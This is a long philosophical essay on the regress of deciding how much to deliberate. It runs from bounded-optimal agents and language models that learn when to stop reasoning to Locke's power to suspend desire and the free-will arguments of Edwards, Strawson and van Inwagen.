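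In their simplest model there is no planning, and the agent only has to decide when to stop. Its answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and each second of delay costs c:

net value = 1 − e^(−k·t_e) − c(t_e + t_mm)

Here k measures how fast the answer improves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping time, t_e = −ln(c/k)/k. If k is 0.1, t_mm is 0.01 seconds and each second of delay reduces the value by 0.04, the agent should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If that reduction doubles, the agent should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

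Once c reaches 0.1, the agent should answer immediately, so the hundredth of a second it spends on the formula is wasted. It can't avoid this, because it has to use the formula to find out that it didn't need to. But the loss is about a thousandth of a unit of utility, so a designer can reasonably ignore it. The method requires a formula that is quick to evaluate and a value of k that somebody has already measured.

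When the agent can also plan, it can use the same approach to divide its time. Suppose that solving a problem takes 100/(1 + t_m) seconds after t_m seconds of planning. Without planning, the agent needs 100 seconds. It should plan until another second of planning would save only a second of work, which happens after 9 seconds. The work then takes 10 seconds, so the total is 19 seconds plus the fixed t_mm.

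A second approach is to learn the rule in advance. Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello estimated the value of different types of computation from experience, and Icard reports that it searched thirteen times more efficiently than the standard algorithm of the time. Its estimates didn't have to form a coherent set of probabilities. Icard suggests that a limited agent may do better with a simple, incorrect model of its own thinking than with an accurate one that takes longer to use. The drawback of learning the rule in advance is inflexibility. Icard gives the example of a program that uses only a list's length to choose among three sorting methods. It is faster than any of the three used alone, but it couldn't use the information that one of them had become unreliable.

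Most of these systems have only one level of thinking about thinking. Icard sketches an agent that could reason at higher levels. Every time it finishes a thought, a simple reflex determines whether it thinks again or acts. If it thinks again, it can take up any question, including how to settle an earlier one. The reflex is more like a table lookup than deliberation, so it needs no earlier decision to guide it. Icard left it to later work to test whether such agents do well.

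Russell took a third approach with Devika Subramanian in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They thought researchers had been assessing the wrong thing. A chess program that eventually finds the best move has a kind of rationality, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent that always chose the best sequence of computations for each decision would be better, but nobody can build one in general, because choosing the sequence also takes computing. They proposed assessing complete programs instead. For a given machine M and environment E, a program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run would perform better in E:

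best program = argmax over programs l that run on M of performance(l, M, E)

"Performance" here covers everything the program does, including how long it takes. If the program reasons about its own reasoning, the delay lowers its score like any other delay. In Mongin's firm, each level of planning left out its own cost, which only the next level counted. Here the score already includes the time spent at every level, so nothing is left to count at run time. If a machine could run only Icard's eight agents, the one that used the rule would be bounded-optimal, with a score of 68.5, however crude its rule was.

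Russell and Subramanian chose programs because designers control programs, which produce both actions and computations. They also note that it is hard to justify a poor sequence of computations if we consider only one decision. A program runs in many situations, and the best program overall may handle some of them badly. Similarly, Thorstad's traveller used a good method but ended up with a poor booking.

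### Language models that control their reasoning

Language models have made the problem more pressing. Many now write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. They often reason at length about easy questions, and sometimes abandon a correct answer after reaching it.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe an early attempt to train models with the value of computation. In 2024 De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a model for each chain of reasoning according to

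log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × length

where "answer" means the correct answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helped, and γ is the price of a token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the model writes 200 tokens, which costs 0.2. If this raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 0.59 and the reasoning was worthwhile. If it raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the gain is only 0.04. Models trained this way wrote less on easier problems. The match with Russell and Wefald's definition isn't exact, though. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of being right earns 0.69, more than going from 50% to 90%, although it would rarely improve a decision.

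Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to choose its effort before it starts. The first token of every response has to be NoThink, Short or Long. A correct answer earns the following reward, depending on the mode and on how many tokens the model used:

| Tokens used | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
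| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wrong answers earn nothing. An answer also counts as wrong if it runs past 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode.

Suppose long reasoning would solve a certain kind of problem 90% of the time. With these rewards, a NoThink answer of 256 tokens has a higher expected reward than long reasoning if it is right more than 0.9/1.25 = 72% of the time. The model can therefore increase its expected reward by answering briefly, even if this lowers its accuracy on such problems by up to 18 percentage points.

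In practice the model lost much less accuracy. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 78.2%, compared with 79.6% for the original model, and the average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. It was more accurate in its brief modes than in Long mode, which suggests that it used Long mode for harder problems. On easier school problems it used 76% fewer tokens.

The training was fragile because if one mode earns slightly more reward early on, the model uses it more, gets more practice with it and soon abandons the others. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented this by forcing the model to try all three modes at first, then pushing it to use each about a third of the time. An earlier version with two modes failed on a number puzzle called Countdown. The puzzles were all about equally hard, so telling them apart brought no benefit, and the model settled on a single mode.

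Choosing at the start is useful because a model may not recover from a bad beginning. Oh and Gobet cite a finding that models which start with a poor approach lose nearly 20% in accuracy, and that checking their work afterwards rarely helps. But it may not be clear from a question alone how much reasoning it needs. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, therefore trained a separate controller, a model with 4 billion parameters, to supervise another model as it reasons. At the end of a paragraph, the controller reads the reasoning so far and either lets it continue or tells the other model to be more concise, skip to the essential steps, or finish. In training, every wrong answer received the same penalty, and a correct one earned a bonus if it was shorter than the other correct attempts at the same problem.

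Across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, the controller raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 4.7 percentage points and shortened its text by 53.3%. Some of the individual gains are small in absolute terms. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the increase from 50.0% to 56.7% meant two more problems solved. The controller also worked with models that weren't used in its training. It improved the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.9 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 62.1% with the controller and 62.3% without it, but the controller shortened the text by 45.6%.

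Wen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with 552 billion parameters, as the controller. Their own controller, which was less than a hundredth of its size but trained specifically to stop at the right time, achieved accuracy 7.6 points higher on average across five benchmarks.

The reward in this study counts only the tokens that the supervised model writes. It leaves out the computation the controller uses to read and choose, even though the controller is more than half the size of the 7-billion-parameter model it supervises and must repeatedly read that model's reasoning. The reduction in text is therefore not the same as the reduction in computation. Hacking's pencil example raises the same issue, but the controller's computation, unlike his ten minutes, may be too large to ignore.

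Explicit meta-reasoning can also work. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that decides, as a separate step, what work is worth doing next, including work that builds on its earlier results. On four benchmarks and with three frontier models, it did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets. It also used more of its computation budget, so part of the gain may come from thinking more rather than choosing better. If so, it did better partly because it avoided the one-step rule's flaw of stopping too soon.

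*DeepJEPA* (2026) applies that rule inside a world model, a program that predicts what would happen if an agent acted in a certain way. A planner uses these predictions to compare possible courses of action. The model can refine its prediction for each step of each course up to four times, and it continues only while the estimated benefit of the next refinement exceeds a set amount. Looking one step ahead may do little harm with at most four refinements, but the model would skip any refinement that helps only when another follows it.

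### Whether the designer inherits the regress

The regress ends in a running program. Kassenaar and colleagues' model writes the token "Short" because training made it likely to, without first deliberating about whether to, just as Suzy thought of Jack without first deciding to. A trained rule needs no earlier choice by the agent, and its score can take into account the computing resources it uses.

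The designers still had to make some choices. Kassenaar and colleagues chose rewards of 1.3, 1.2 and 1.0 for the three modes, before any reduction for length. They also chose the two token limits and the target of one third. Wen and colleagues chose the size of the bonus for a short answer. These numbers set how much thinking a correct answer is worth, and training can't supply them because it uses them to tell better behaviour from worse. The designers could also have asked whether it was worth looking for different numbers, and how long to look.

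So the regress of effort passes to the designer, but the effort can be worthwhile because it serves many later decisions, as it was for the agent who worked out once and for all whether to rank her tests. Kassenaar and colleagues' model saves almost 2,000 tokens on each question like those in MATH500. The designers also don't need a perfect method. They changed their first design after it failed on Countdown, and at some point they stopped adjusting and published, presumably without proving that this was the best moment to stop. Whether designers can be justified in stopping at a finite level depends on whether people in general can, and building a machine doesn't change that.

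Training also uses information that the agent won't have later. Wen and colleagues' controller learned from problems whose answers the researchers already knew. *DeepJEPA*'s model learned when to continue by comparing its predictions with what actually happened next, which it can't see when in use. The resulting rule is good because it fits facts about the training problems, whether or not the agent has beliefs about those facts. An adaptive account like Lin's relies on this kind of ground and has the same weakness, because the agent may have no sign that the problems have changed. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trains models to switch between thinking and not thinking. Its stated limitations include testing only models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and training mainly on mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

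Such a model also differs from an evaluation-following agent in how it responds to the stakes of a task. Suppose someone asks for the total of a restaurant bill and then for the total of several doses of a drug. The sums are equally hard, but a mistake in the second could kill somebody. An evaluation-following agent would check the doses more carefully, because it values a life more than a small amount of money. Kassenaar and colleagues' reward for a correct answer of a given length in a given mode is the same in both cases. To make the model treat them differently, its designers would have to make the penalty for an error depend on the stakes, much as Icard's rule made the number of samples depend on the resources each one used. The model would then need to estimate the stakes before deciding how long to think.

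## Locke's power to suspend and examine, and the regress objection to it

A trained program checks its work if its designer has given it that habit, but John Locke thought that people can stop and examine a matter for themselves. He considered this the most important freedom for their happiness. He introduced the idea in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, in 1694, after a friend found a serious problem in the first edition.

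### Molyneux's objection

Locke defined freedom as the power to do something or not to do it, as one wills. In one of his examples, a man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He stays willingly, but he isn't free, because he couldn't leave if he willed to. The definition covers what a person can do once she wills it, but not what leads her to will one thing rather than another.

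Locke's first answer was that the will follows the greater apparent good. He thought good and evil were just pleasure and pain, or whatever produces them. On this view, people choose whatever seems likely to bring them the most pleasure and the least pain, which makes them much like evaluation-following agents.

In 1692 Locke asked William Molyneux for comments. Molyneux worried, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, that this theory traced sin to the understanding and not to the will. He thought it harsh that "a Man shall be Damn'd, because he understands no better than he does". People often misjudge what will make them happy. Some underestimate distant pleasures, and others get a fact wrong, such as whether bloodletting relieves gout. If they always will what looks best to them, their only mistake is a false belief, for which they may not be to blame.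 Locke accepted the criticism.

### Uneasiness and the power to suspend

In the second edition of the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke said that uneasiness determines the will. He counted as uneasiness any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind, including the discomfort of wanting something one doesn't have. A drunkard may know that he is ruining his health and still go to the tavern, because he is thirsty and misses his companions. The thought of good health doesn't move him unless he feels uneasy at losing it. The will ordinarily follows the most pressing uneasiness that the person thinks she can remove.

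This explains how people can act against their own judgement, but not why they deserve blame for it, since they have little control over what makes them uneasy. So Locke added that the mind has, in most cases, "a power to suspend the execution and satisfaction of any of its desires". While a person suspends a desire, she can examine the thing she wants and compare it with other things she might pursue.

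Examining a desire has to change how the agent feels as well as what she believes. Suppose the drunkard's desire for the tavern has a strength of 8 and his fear for his health a strength of 3. He will go if he acts at once, but if he first thinks about what drinking is doing to him, his fear might rise to 9 and keep him at home. In *Locke on Freedom, Moral Agency, and the Space of Reasons*, Viljanen (2024) gives a milder example. A speaker is worrying about an unfinished conference talk when his neighbour invites him over for beer. He remembers the hangover he had last time, feels a touch of panic at having another on the day of his talk, and declines.

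People mainly have the power to suspend when considering something they might do later. A man who is already walking can't put off the question of whether to stop, because he will keep walking or stop while he considers it, and Locke counts either as willed. Someone on the rack also can't set his pain aside and think about something else.

Locke could answer Molyneux by appealing to the power to suspend. A person who chooses badly deserves punishment if he has misled himself "by a too hasty choice of his own making". He may have understood no better when he acted, but he could have stopped to improve his understanding first.

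### What moves the will to suspend

This answer works only if people are to blame for failing to stop. The regress objection challenges that:

1. A person is to blame for a hasty act only if she is to blame for not suspending the desire that led to it.
2. Whether she suspends a desire depends on her will.
3. Either some uneasiness determines her will in this matter, or nothing does.
4. If some uneasiness does, her failure to suspend has the same kind of cause as the hasty act. So she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for not suspending the desire behind that failure, and the same question arises again.
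5. If nothing does, Locke's theory that uneasiness moves the will has an exception.

Suppose the drunkard is also uneasy about acting in haste, with a strength of 5. If the most pressing uneasiness always determines what he does, his desire of 8 for the tavern will make him go before he has thought about it. To blame him for not stopping, we would have to say that he should have suspended his desire not to stop, which would have needed yet another uneasiness. Rickless (2023), in *Locke on Free Will and Epistemic Responsibility*, points out that the drunkard would then have to be at fault for infinitely many failures to suspend before he could be at fault for going to the tavern.

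The causes of his behaviour needn't form such a series. His worry about haste might come from last week's headache, and we can explain why the worry was weak without mentioning any earlier act of suspension. The regress comes from the first step, which requires one fault to depend on another.

### Leibniz on preparing the mind

In the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, his commentary on Locke's book, Leibniz objects to Locke's claim that a person who considers an action must will either to do it or not to do it. He replies that people often put off choosing, especially when other thoughts interrupt them. He mentions a court in ancient Athens that found a case too difficult and adjourned it for a hundred years, which had much the same effect as an acquittal even though the judges never decided to acquit.

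If postponement can happen like this, we don't always need an act of will to explain a delay. But Locke needs more than this, because he thinks people deserve blame for failing to stop, and a person doesn't deserve blame just because no stray thought happened to interrupt them.

Leibniz also says that we can suspend a desire strong enough to move us only if contrary inclinations already in the mind hold it back. We can't produce these inclinations on demand. We can turn our attention to something else, but a person overcome by passion may not think to. Leibniz therefore recommends preparing the mind in advance, for instance by making a habit of pausing now and then to ask what one is doing and why.

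Leibniz's appeal to habit is a good answer to what causes suspension, because a person with the habit pauses without first having to decide to pause. His advice resembles Icard's point about design, since the time to work on the habit is when no temptation is pressing. But the appeal to habit only postpones the question of blame. The drunkard never trained himself to pause, and we can ask what would have moved him to start training.

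### Edwards on suspending as an act of will

In *Freedom of the Will* (1754, section *Concerning the Determination of the Will*), the New England theologian Jonathan Edwards argues that the strongest motive always determines the will. By a motive he means everything that moves the mind towards a choice, taken together. A drunkard may judge that his future misery will outweigh the pleasure of drinking. But the pleasure is closer and he imagines it more vividly, so drinking now may still appear more agreeable than abstaining. His reason's judgment is one influence on his will, and others can override it.

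Edwards thinks his theory includes Locke's, since people find it agreeable to get rid of uneasiness. On his view, someone who pauses before drinking also follows the strongest motive, because pausing appears more agreeable at that moment than drinking.

Elsewhere in the book, Edwards responds to opponents who say that the will's liberty consists in its power to suspend volition until the mind has considered the matter. He argues that suspending is an act of volition, both because the mind chooses to suspend for some reason and because the will could not otherwise exercise its liberty in suspending. On the opponents' account, it is also the only free act, because liberty consists in it. Edwards then asks what makes this act free. If an act is free only when the agent could have suspended it and considered first, then suspending is free only if she could have suspended that act too and considered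 first, and so on without end.

The regress objection works against anyone who holds that every free act needs the possibility of an earlier suspension. Locke can avoid it by applying his ordinary definition of freedom, on which the drunkard is free to suspend his desire if he can suspend it or not, as he wills. That definition doesn't require a second suspension. But Molyneux could then ask whether it is any less harsh to damn a man because his fear of acting hastily was too weak.

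Edwards's principle is also less informative than it looks. He admits that a thing's appearing most agreeable and the mind's preferring it are "scarcely distinct", so saying that the drunkard paused because pausing appeared most agreeable is close to saying that he paused because he preferred to. To give a more informative explanation, Edwards needs his other claim, that each motive has some tendency to move the will before the choice takes place, but this is much harder to test.

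### An exception, a power or an absence

Some readers, including Peter Schouls and E. J. Lowe, take Locke to accept something like the exception in the fifth step. On their libertarian reading, a person can suspend a desire without any uneasiness determining her to do so. Locke does say that the most pressing uneasiness determines the will "for the most part, but not always". But he also ridicules the idea that freedom means escaping the guidance of reason, since madmen and fools would then be the only free people. In 1701 he told the Dutch theologian Philip van Limborch that nobody can will against the judgement of the understanding. These remarks are mainly about how judgement guides the will, so they don't quite settle what starts an examination.

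On a compatibilist reading, suspending is one more thing that people can do if they will to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Locke would have accepted compatibilism if asked, though it cautions that he may not have thought of uneasiness as a cause that leaves only one possible result. Leisinger (2021), in *Locke on the Motivation to Suspend Desire*, argues that the desire to avoid the evils that might follow from acting too soon can motivate suspending, even when it isn't the person's most pressing desire. The drunkard's worry of strength 5 could then hold back his desire of strength 8. This lets Locke keep the claim that uneasiness moves the will, but something other than the relative strength of the desires must settle whether someone will suspend.

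Walsh and Lennon (2019), in *Absential Suspension*, reject the second step. They argue that suspension is the absence of an act of will. While a person deliberates about what to will, she hasn't willed it yet, so suspending and deliberating are the same state. If suspending were itself an act of will, it would compete with the desires it was supposed to let her assess. They find the same idea in the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, who thought that someone tempted by an honour can see that it isn't all he wants, and so not settle for it.

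On this reading, no chain of volitions can start. Walsh and Lennon also explain why one person suspends and another doesn't. A person suspends when the thing in front of her doesn't match the more distant goods she has made part of her happiness. A miser doesn't pause before refusing to give to charity, because he long ago took money to be what would make him happy, and he is to blame for choosing that goal carelessly. But Walsh and Lennon say that uneasiness determined that choice too, and that such choices depend on upbringing, education and experience, so even without a regress of volitions, the question of blame moves back to the miser's childhood.

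Some passages in Locke are also hard to reconcile with Walsh and Lennon's reading. Locke says that someone who can control his passions in front of a prince can control them when alone, if he wills to. Rickless takes this to show that suspension is voluntary, and adds that Locke describes it with verbs such as "stop", "hold" and "hinder", which suggest effort. He also doubts that blame would make sense if suspension simply happened to people. Walsh and Lennon can answer that people influence suspension indirectly, through the goals they choose.

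### Where freedom lies once the examination begins

Viljanen thinks the debate about what starts suspension has distracted readers from what Locke cared about most. He places Locke's freedom in the deliberation that follows suspension, when a person asks which considerations justify an action. Viljanen holds that this is a matter of reasons, not causes. He compares it to mathematics, since Locke thought moral truths could be proved, and a proof is valid or invalid whatever caused someone to accept it. After reaching a judgement, the person may still have to make herself uneasy about falling short of it, and that uneasiness does cause her to act.

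This gives deliberation a role it doesn't have in a contest between desires. But good reasoning can't explain why someone who never began to reason is to blame. Viljanen treats that question as secondary and finds the evidence about Locke's answer limited and mixed.

Leisinger, in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, connects liberty and suspension more closely than most readers do. Most readers think Locke's liberty is only the power to act as one wills. By that definition, a kleptomaniac with an irresistible compulsion is free to steal a necklace, as long as she would leave it alone if she willed to. Leisinger argues that Locke required more, because Locke says we wouldn't be free if anything but our own judgement determined us. Pain and habit can distort that judgement. A hungry person may judge that he needs a whole bag of crisps now, when he would do better to wait for dinner,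 and a child raised in privilege may grow up judging that she can't be happy without riches. Without the power to suspend, such people would seldom get the chance to correct their judgement by reasoning, and so would seldom be free.

If Leisinger is right, the power to suspend is essential to Locke's view of freedom and not just useful for staying happy. But it may fail when people need it most, because the hunger that distorts someone's judgement about the crisps can also distort their judgement about whether to stop and think.

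### When to stop examining

Rickless turns this difficulty into a second regress, about when to stop examining. In his example, Sally has just finished her doctorate and has job offers from the small college where she studied and a large university in a big city. She is fond of the college, but she suspends her desire to accept its offer and looks into both places. She learns that the college has lost some of its endowment and that its philosophers are unhappy, though probably not for long. Then she stops looking and accepts the college's offer.

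Sally's fondness for the college may have made her stop investigating too soon. To check, she could ask friends whether she is being sentimental, or consider whether strong attachments have misled her before. But this is another investigation, and some other bias might lead her to end it early. Rickless concludes that Locke faces a dilemma. If any examination is enough, however short, Sally has done her duty even if she stopped because she didn't want to hear more bad news. But if she has to check every decision to stop, she can never finish.

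Rickless considers three responses Locke could give and rejects them all. Locke could say that people have no duty to examine beyond some minimum, which Rickless thinks is a moral mistake. He could give up the view that uneasiness usually determines when people stop examining, but that view is central to his later theory. Or he could say there is an objective way to tell how much examination is enough. Locke seems to want this, since he says people should examine a matter "as far forth as the weight of the thing requires". Rickless replies that nobody has a manual or a measuring stick for this.

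His objection to the last option is too quick, because there can be a right amount of examination even without a manual. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that Sally's fondness has made her stop too soon, that asking friends would reveal this half the time, and that she would then gain 10 by looking further. Asking them is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1. An equally good check on whether she has stopped asking too soon can protect at most that gain of 1, so it is worth at most 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. The next check is worth at most 0.01, and soon no further check is worth the effort.

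So she doesn't have to keep examining forever, but she may not be able to tell where to stop. If her fondness makes her put the chance of bias at 0.01, asking her friends will seem worth only 0.05, and she will skip it even if the effort of asking is only 0.1. She would be following her evaluation and would still have examined too little. Whether she is to blame depends on whether she is responsible for the fondness that misled her.

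### Strawson on being responsible for oneself

Galen Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) argues that nobody is responsible for such things in the deepest sense. His argument doesn't mention uneasiness, so it applies to any theory of what moves the will:

1. When a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her character, values and preferences.
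2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in the ways that matter to the act.
3. To be responsible for how she is, she must have chosen to be that way and brought it about.
4. She could have chosen this only by relying on values and preferences she already had.
5. To be responsible for that choice, she must have chosen those values and preferences too, by relying on still earlier ones.

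Nobody can complete this series, so Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything. He thinks this holds whether or not determinism is true, because a change in someone's character that happens by chance isn't her doing either.

Strawson knows how hard this is to believe. He imagines someone going to buy a cake with her last ten pounds when she sees a person collecting money for charity outside the shop. She stops, and it seems completely clear to her that what she does next is up to her. Locke valued this kind of pause. But whether she stops, how long she thinks and what finally moves her all depend on what she is already like. Leibniz's advice to train the mind beforehand doesn't help, because only people with a certain kind of character will take it.

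Strawson has in mind a kind of responsibility so strong that, if people had it, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them. Locke and Molyneux were discussing this kind of responsibility, though it might seem too strong a requirement for an account of everyday blame.

### Whether the same stopping points are available

Strawson's regress resembles the regress of decision costs, in which the question at each step is whether the method of deciding was worth the effort. In Strawson's, the question is whether the person chose the character that led to her last choice. Answering it leads back in time through choices that must actually have been made, and a person's life is too short to contain them all. This makes Strawson's regress closer to Ryle's regress of mental acts than to the regress of decision costs, which leads to higher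 levels of planning that nobody has to work through in order.

| Possible stopping point | Decision costs | Strawson's regress |
|---|---|---|
| The next step isn't worth the effort | Available | Not available |
| A habit works well | Available on an adaptive account | Not available |
| Someone else did the thinking in advance | Available | Not available |
| A complete set of options | Available in Lipman's model | Not available |
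| Rejecting the demand for a further step | Available | Available, but disputed |

Sally can stop checking for bias when another check isn't worth the time and effort. Strawson's regress has no such stopping point, because each step matters as much as the one before. If she isn't responsible for the values she had at six, and everything since has depended on them, she is no more responsible for the values she has at thirty.

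A reliable habit can make it rational for a person to stop examining, even if she learned the habit from a good teacher. But under Strawson's argument, the teacher's role is a reason to deny that the person is responsible for the habit. Lipman's fixed point doesn't show that she is responsible either. It includes every way she could think about her options, but it takes as given how those options seem to her, and Strawson asks whether she is responsible for that.

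Most compatibilists would choose the last stopping point. They can reject Strawson's second step, just as someone can deny that a choice is rational only if the agent has justified her way of making it. We admire a generous person without asking whether she chose to be generous, and Chrysippus would say that her generous acts are up to her. But people often blame a cruel man less when they learn that he had a brutal childhood, which suggests that they care where a character came from. If Strawson's second step is true, Locke has no answer to Molyneux, because the drunkard didn't choose to be someone who doesn't stop to think.

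## Whether a deterministic or computational agent deliberates freely

To blame the drunkard for not stopping to think, we have to assume that he could have stopped. In "When Is the Will Free?" (1989), Peter van Inwagen argued that people can rarely do anything except what they actually do, even if determinism is false. He thought that whenever one option seems clearly best, the agent can't take another. If he is right, an agent that follows its evaluations has hardly any freedom in choosing what to examine.

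### When one option is clearly best

Van Inwagen is an incompatibilist, and his case against compatibilism uses a rule he calls Beta. Let N(p) mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. The rule is:

From N(p) and N(if p, then q), infer N(q).

If determinism is true, the state of the world before there were any people, together with the laws of nature, entails everything Ruth does. Nobody has a choice about that state, the laws, or whether they entail what Ruth does. By Beta, Ruth has no choice about what she does.

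As Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, explain, van Inwagen then applied a similar rule to one person at one moment. Nightingale is anxiously waiting for a phone call, and the phone rings:

1. Nightingale now has no choice about the fact that he very much wants to answer and has no desire not to.
2. He now has no choice about the fact that, if this is what he wants, he will answer.
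3. So he will answer, and he has no choice about it.

None of this assumes determinism. Van Inwagen gave parallel arguments about acts a person finds morally indefensible and acts that seem the obvious thing to do. That leaves three kinds of case in which someone might be able to do otherwise: a choice between equally attractive things, a conflict between duty and inclination, and a conflict between values that have no common measure. In *The scope of free will*, Speaks (2009) reads him as denying that we have a choice even in the first kind, because we have no basis for choosing. According to Vander Laan (2001), in *A Regress Argument for Restrictive Incompatibilism*, van Inwagen has estimated that most of us are free about three times a week.

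An evaluation-following agent seems to be free even less often. Someone torn between duty and inclination may not know what to do, but Ruth will have the scan if her evaluation ranks it first, even by a small margin. She could do otherwise only when her evaluation leaves options tied or unranked, and in those cases it gives her no guidance.

The definition alone doesn't show that Ruth can't phone the specialist first, because it also fits someone who could act against her evaluation but never does. Van Inwagen would have to add that Ruth has no choice about following her evaluation.

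Another gap in van Inwagen's argument matters more for inquiry. He supports the second premise with a conditional that he takes to be a necessary truth, but it covers only people with "no way of getting further relevant information". Ruth can get more information about her treatment, so the conditional doesn't yet apply to her choice between drugs and an operation. It may not apply to her choice between the scan and the phone call either, if she could first ask her doctor where to begin. But, as Lipman noted, she can't investigate every investigation before starting it. When she reaches a step that she can't look into any further, and it's obvious how to take it, van Inwagen's argument applies to her.

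### Summoning a reason to do otherwise

Fischer and Ravizza begin by denying that incompatibilists need Beta. An incompatibilist can argue directly from two principles: nobody can do anything that would require a different past, and nobody can do anything that would require different laws of nature. Someone who argues this way doesn't have to accept van Inwagen's conclusion about Nightingale.

They also think the second premise is ambiguous. Perhaps nobody can perform an action without some desire to, in which case Nightingale can't let the phone ring while having no desire to. But in the same sense, nobody can stand while sitting, yet a seated person can still stand up. Similarly, Nightingale can wait if he can acquire a desire to before the phone stops ringing. For instance, he might wonder whether he is free and let it ring five times to prove that he is.

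They make the same reply about indefensible acts. Augustine wrote that he was attracted to stealing pears as a boy because it was wrong. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment*, kills a pawnbroker to find out whether he dares. One might object that only a mad person would be able to do such things for no good reason. Fischer and Ravizza answer that having an ability is different from using it, since someone can be able to overeat without being a glutton.

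Ruth could similarly phone the specialist first, just to show that the scan wasn't inevitable. If she came to care enough about showing this, phoning would rank highest and she would still be following her evaluation. So even an agent who follows her evaluation can do otherwise, provided she can acquire such a desire in time.

Van Inwagen replied in 1994 that suitable motives are rarely close to a person's state of mind, and that even when they are, she can't always acquire them. Fischer and Ravizza answered that a motive can be within her power even if it is far from anything she is thinking about. In their example, a thoroughly unmusical person who dislikes Scottish music could still take up the bagpipes.

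Vander Laan tries to settle the matter with a regress argument. Generating a desire is an action, so if every action requires a desire to perform it, Ruth can generate a desire to phone first only if she wants to generate it. If she lacks this second desire, she must be free to generate it, which requires a third, and so on. People seldom have desires about their desires, and nobody can form an endless series of them, particularly since they would have to form one after another and each would take some time. Vander Laan concludes that we are rarely free. Even if we were free 32 times a day, for up to a minute each time, that would be less than 4% of our waking hours.

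The argument resembles the one against Locke's power to suspend desire, but it is weak when applied to inquiry because it assumes that a person can acquire a desire by acting only if she acts in order to acquire it. Suppose Ruth opens the clinic's leaflet to find out where to park, and reads that the specialist has a free hour today. She now wants to phone first, although she never wanted to want that. Vander Laan could reply that she stumbled on this desire rather than freely generating it. But if she makes a habit of looking for reasons against the obvious choice, her wish to find such reasons can lead to many new desires without a separate wish to have each one.

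Vander Laan thinks his opponents' best hope lies in the weak and often unnoticed desires that oppose what we do. Someone who rejects superstition may still feel slightly inclined to avoid the 13th floor, and might be able to strengthen that inclination until she acts on it. *Are We Rarely Free?* (2002), a response published a year later, rejects both of the usual kinds of argument for rare freedom, those meant to show that unfree situations predominate and those meant to show that the situations where we seem free are rare.

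If freedom is rare, responsibility may be rare too. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still holds that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she was able to act otherwise on some occasion. He can trace responsibility for an unfree act back to an earlier free one, as when we blame a drunk driver because he chose to drink. Fischer and Ravizza object with the case of Betty, who absorbed a mild patriotism as a child and never had occasion to question it. When a foreign agent asks her to sell secrets, she refuses at once. By van Inwagen's standard she couldn't have done otherwise, and no earlier conflict formed her patriotism, so she would get no credit for refusing. Most people would likewise get no credit for how they begin most inquiries, because they begin them the way they were brought up to.

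### Letting chance choose the considerations

Libertarians want free choices to be undetermined, but a choice that departs by chance from what the agent thinks best looks like a malfunction. To avoid this problem, Daniel Dennett suggested a two-stage model in 1978, in which chance affects which considerations come to mind and the agent's evaluation of them then determines what she does. Alfred Mele developed a similar proposal in 1995.

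Suppose the specialist once treated Ruth's sister for the same trouble, and there is a 50% chance that Ruth will remember this before she chooses where to begin:

| | Value of scanning first | Value of phoning first |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't remember | 8 | 6 |
| She remembers | 8 | 10 |

She phones if she remembers her sister and has the scan if she doesn't. Either choice makes sense given what she had in mind, and the past does not determine which she will make until she remembers or fails to. If chance acted after her evaluation instead, she might remember her sister, judge phoning better, and find herself booking the scan anyway.

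On this model Ruth is therefore still rational, but it is harder to see how she has control. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, remarks that when someone decides by tossing a coin, the coin determines the decision and the person doesn't. In a thought experiment by van Inwagen, quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), God returns the universe a thousand times to exactly its state before a choice. If the choice were Ruth's, she would phone in about 500 of the replays and have the scan in the rest. The only relevant difference between the two groups is whether a memory came to her, and she did nothing to bring that about.

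*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* objects that van Inwagen wrongly assumes chance causes actions directly. This objection fairly defends the two-stage model against the charge that Ruth acts at random. But *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* argues that if an agent selects one of two causally possible futures, libertarians must also explain how it is up to her which one becomes actual. Nothing in Ruth's evaluation made it up to her whether she remembered her sister.

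Compare Ruth with two people in a deterministic world who have the same values. One is certain to remember and gets 10, while the other is certain not to and gets 8. Ruth gets 9 on average, and has no more control over her memory than they have over theirs. This fits Mele's modest defence of the model, which is that nobody controls everything that comes to mind, even in a deterministic world, so a little chance at this stage takes no control away. The chance means that the past leaves more than one choice possible, which is enough for a libertarian who wanted only that, but it doesn't give Ruth any more control.

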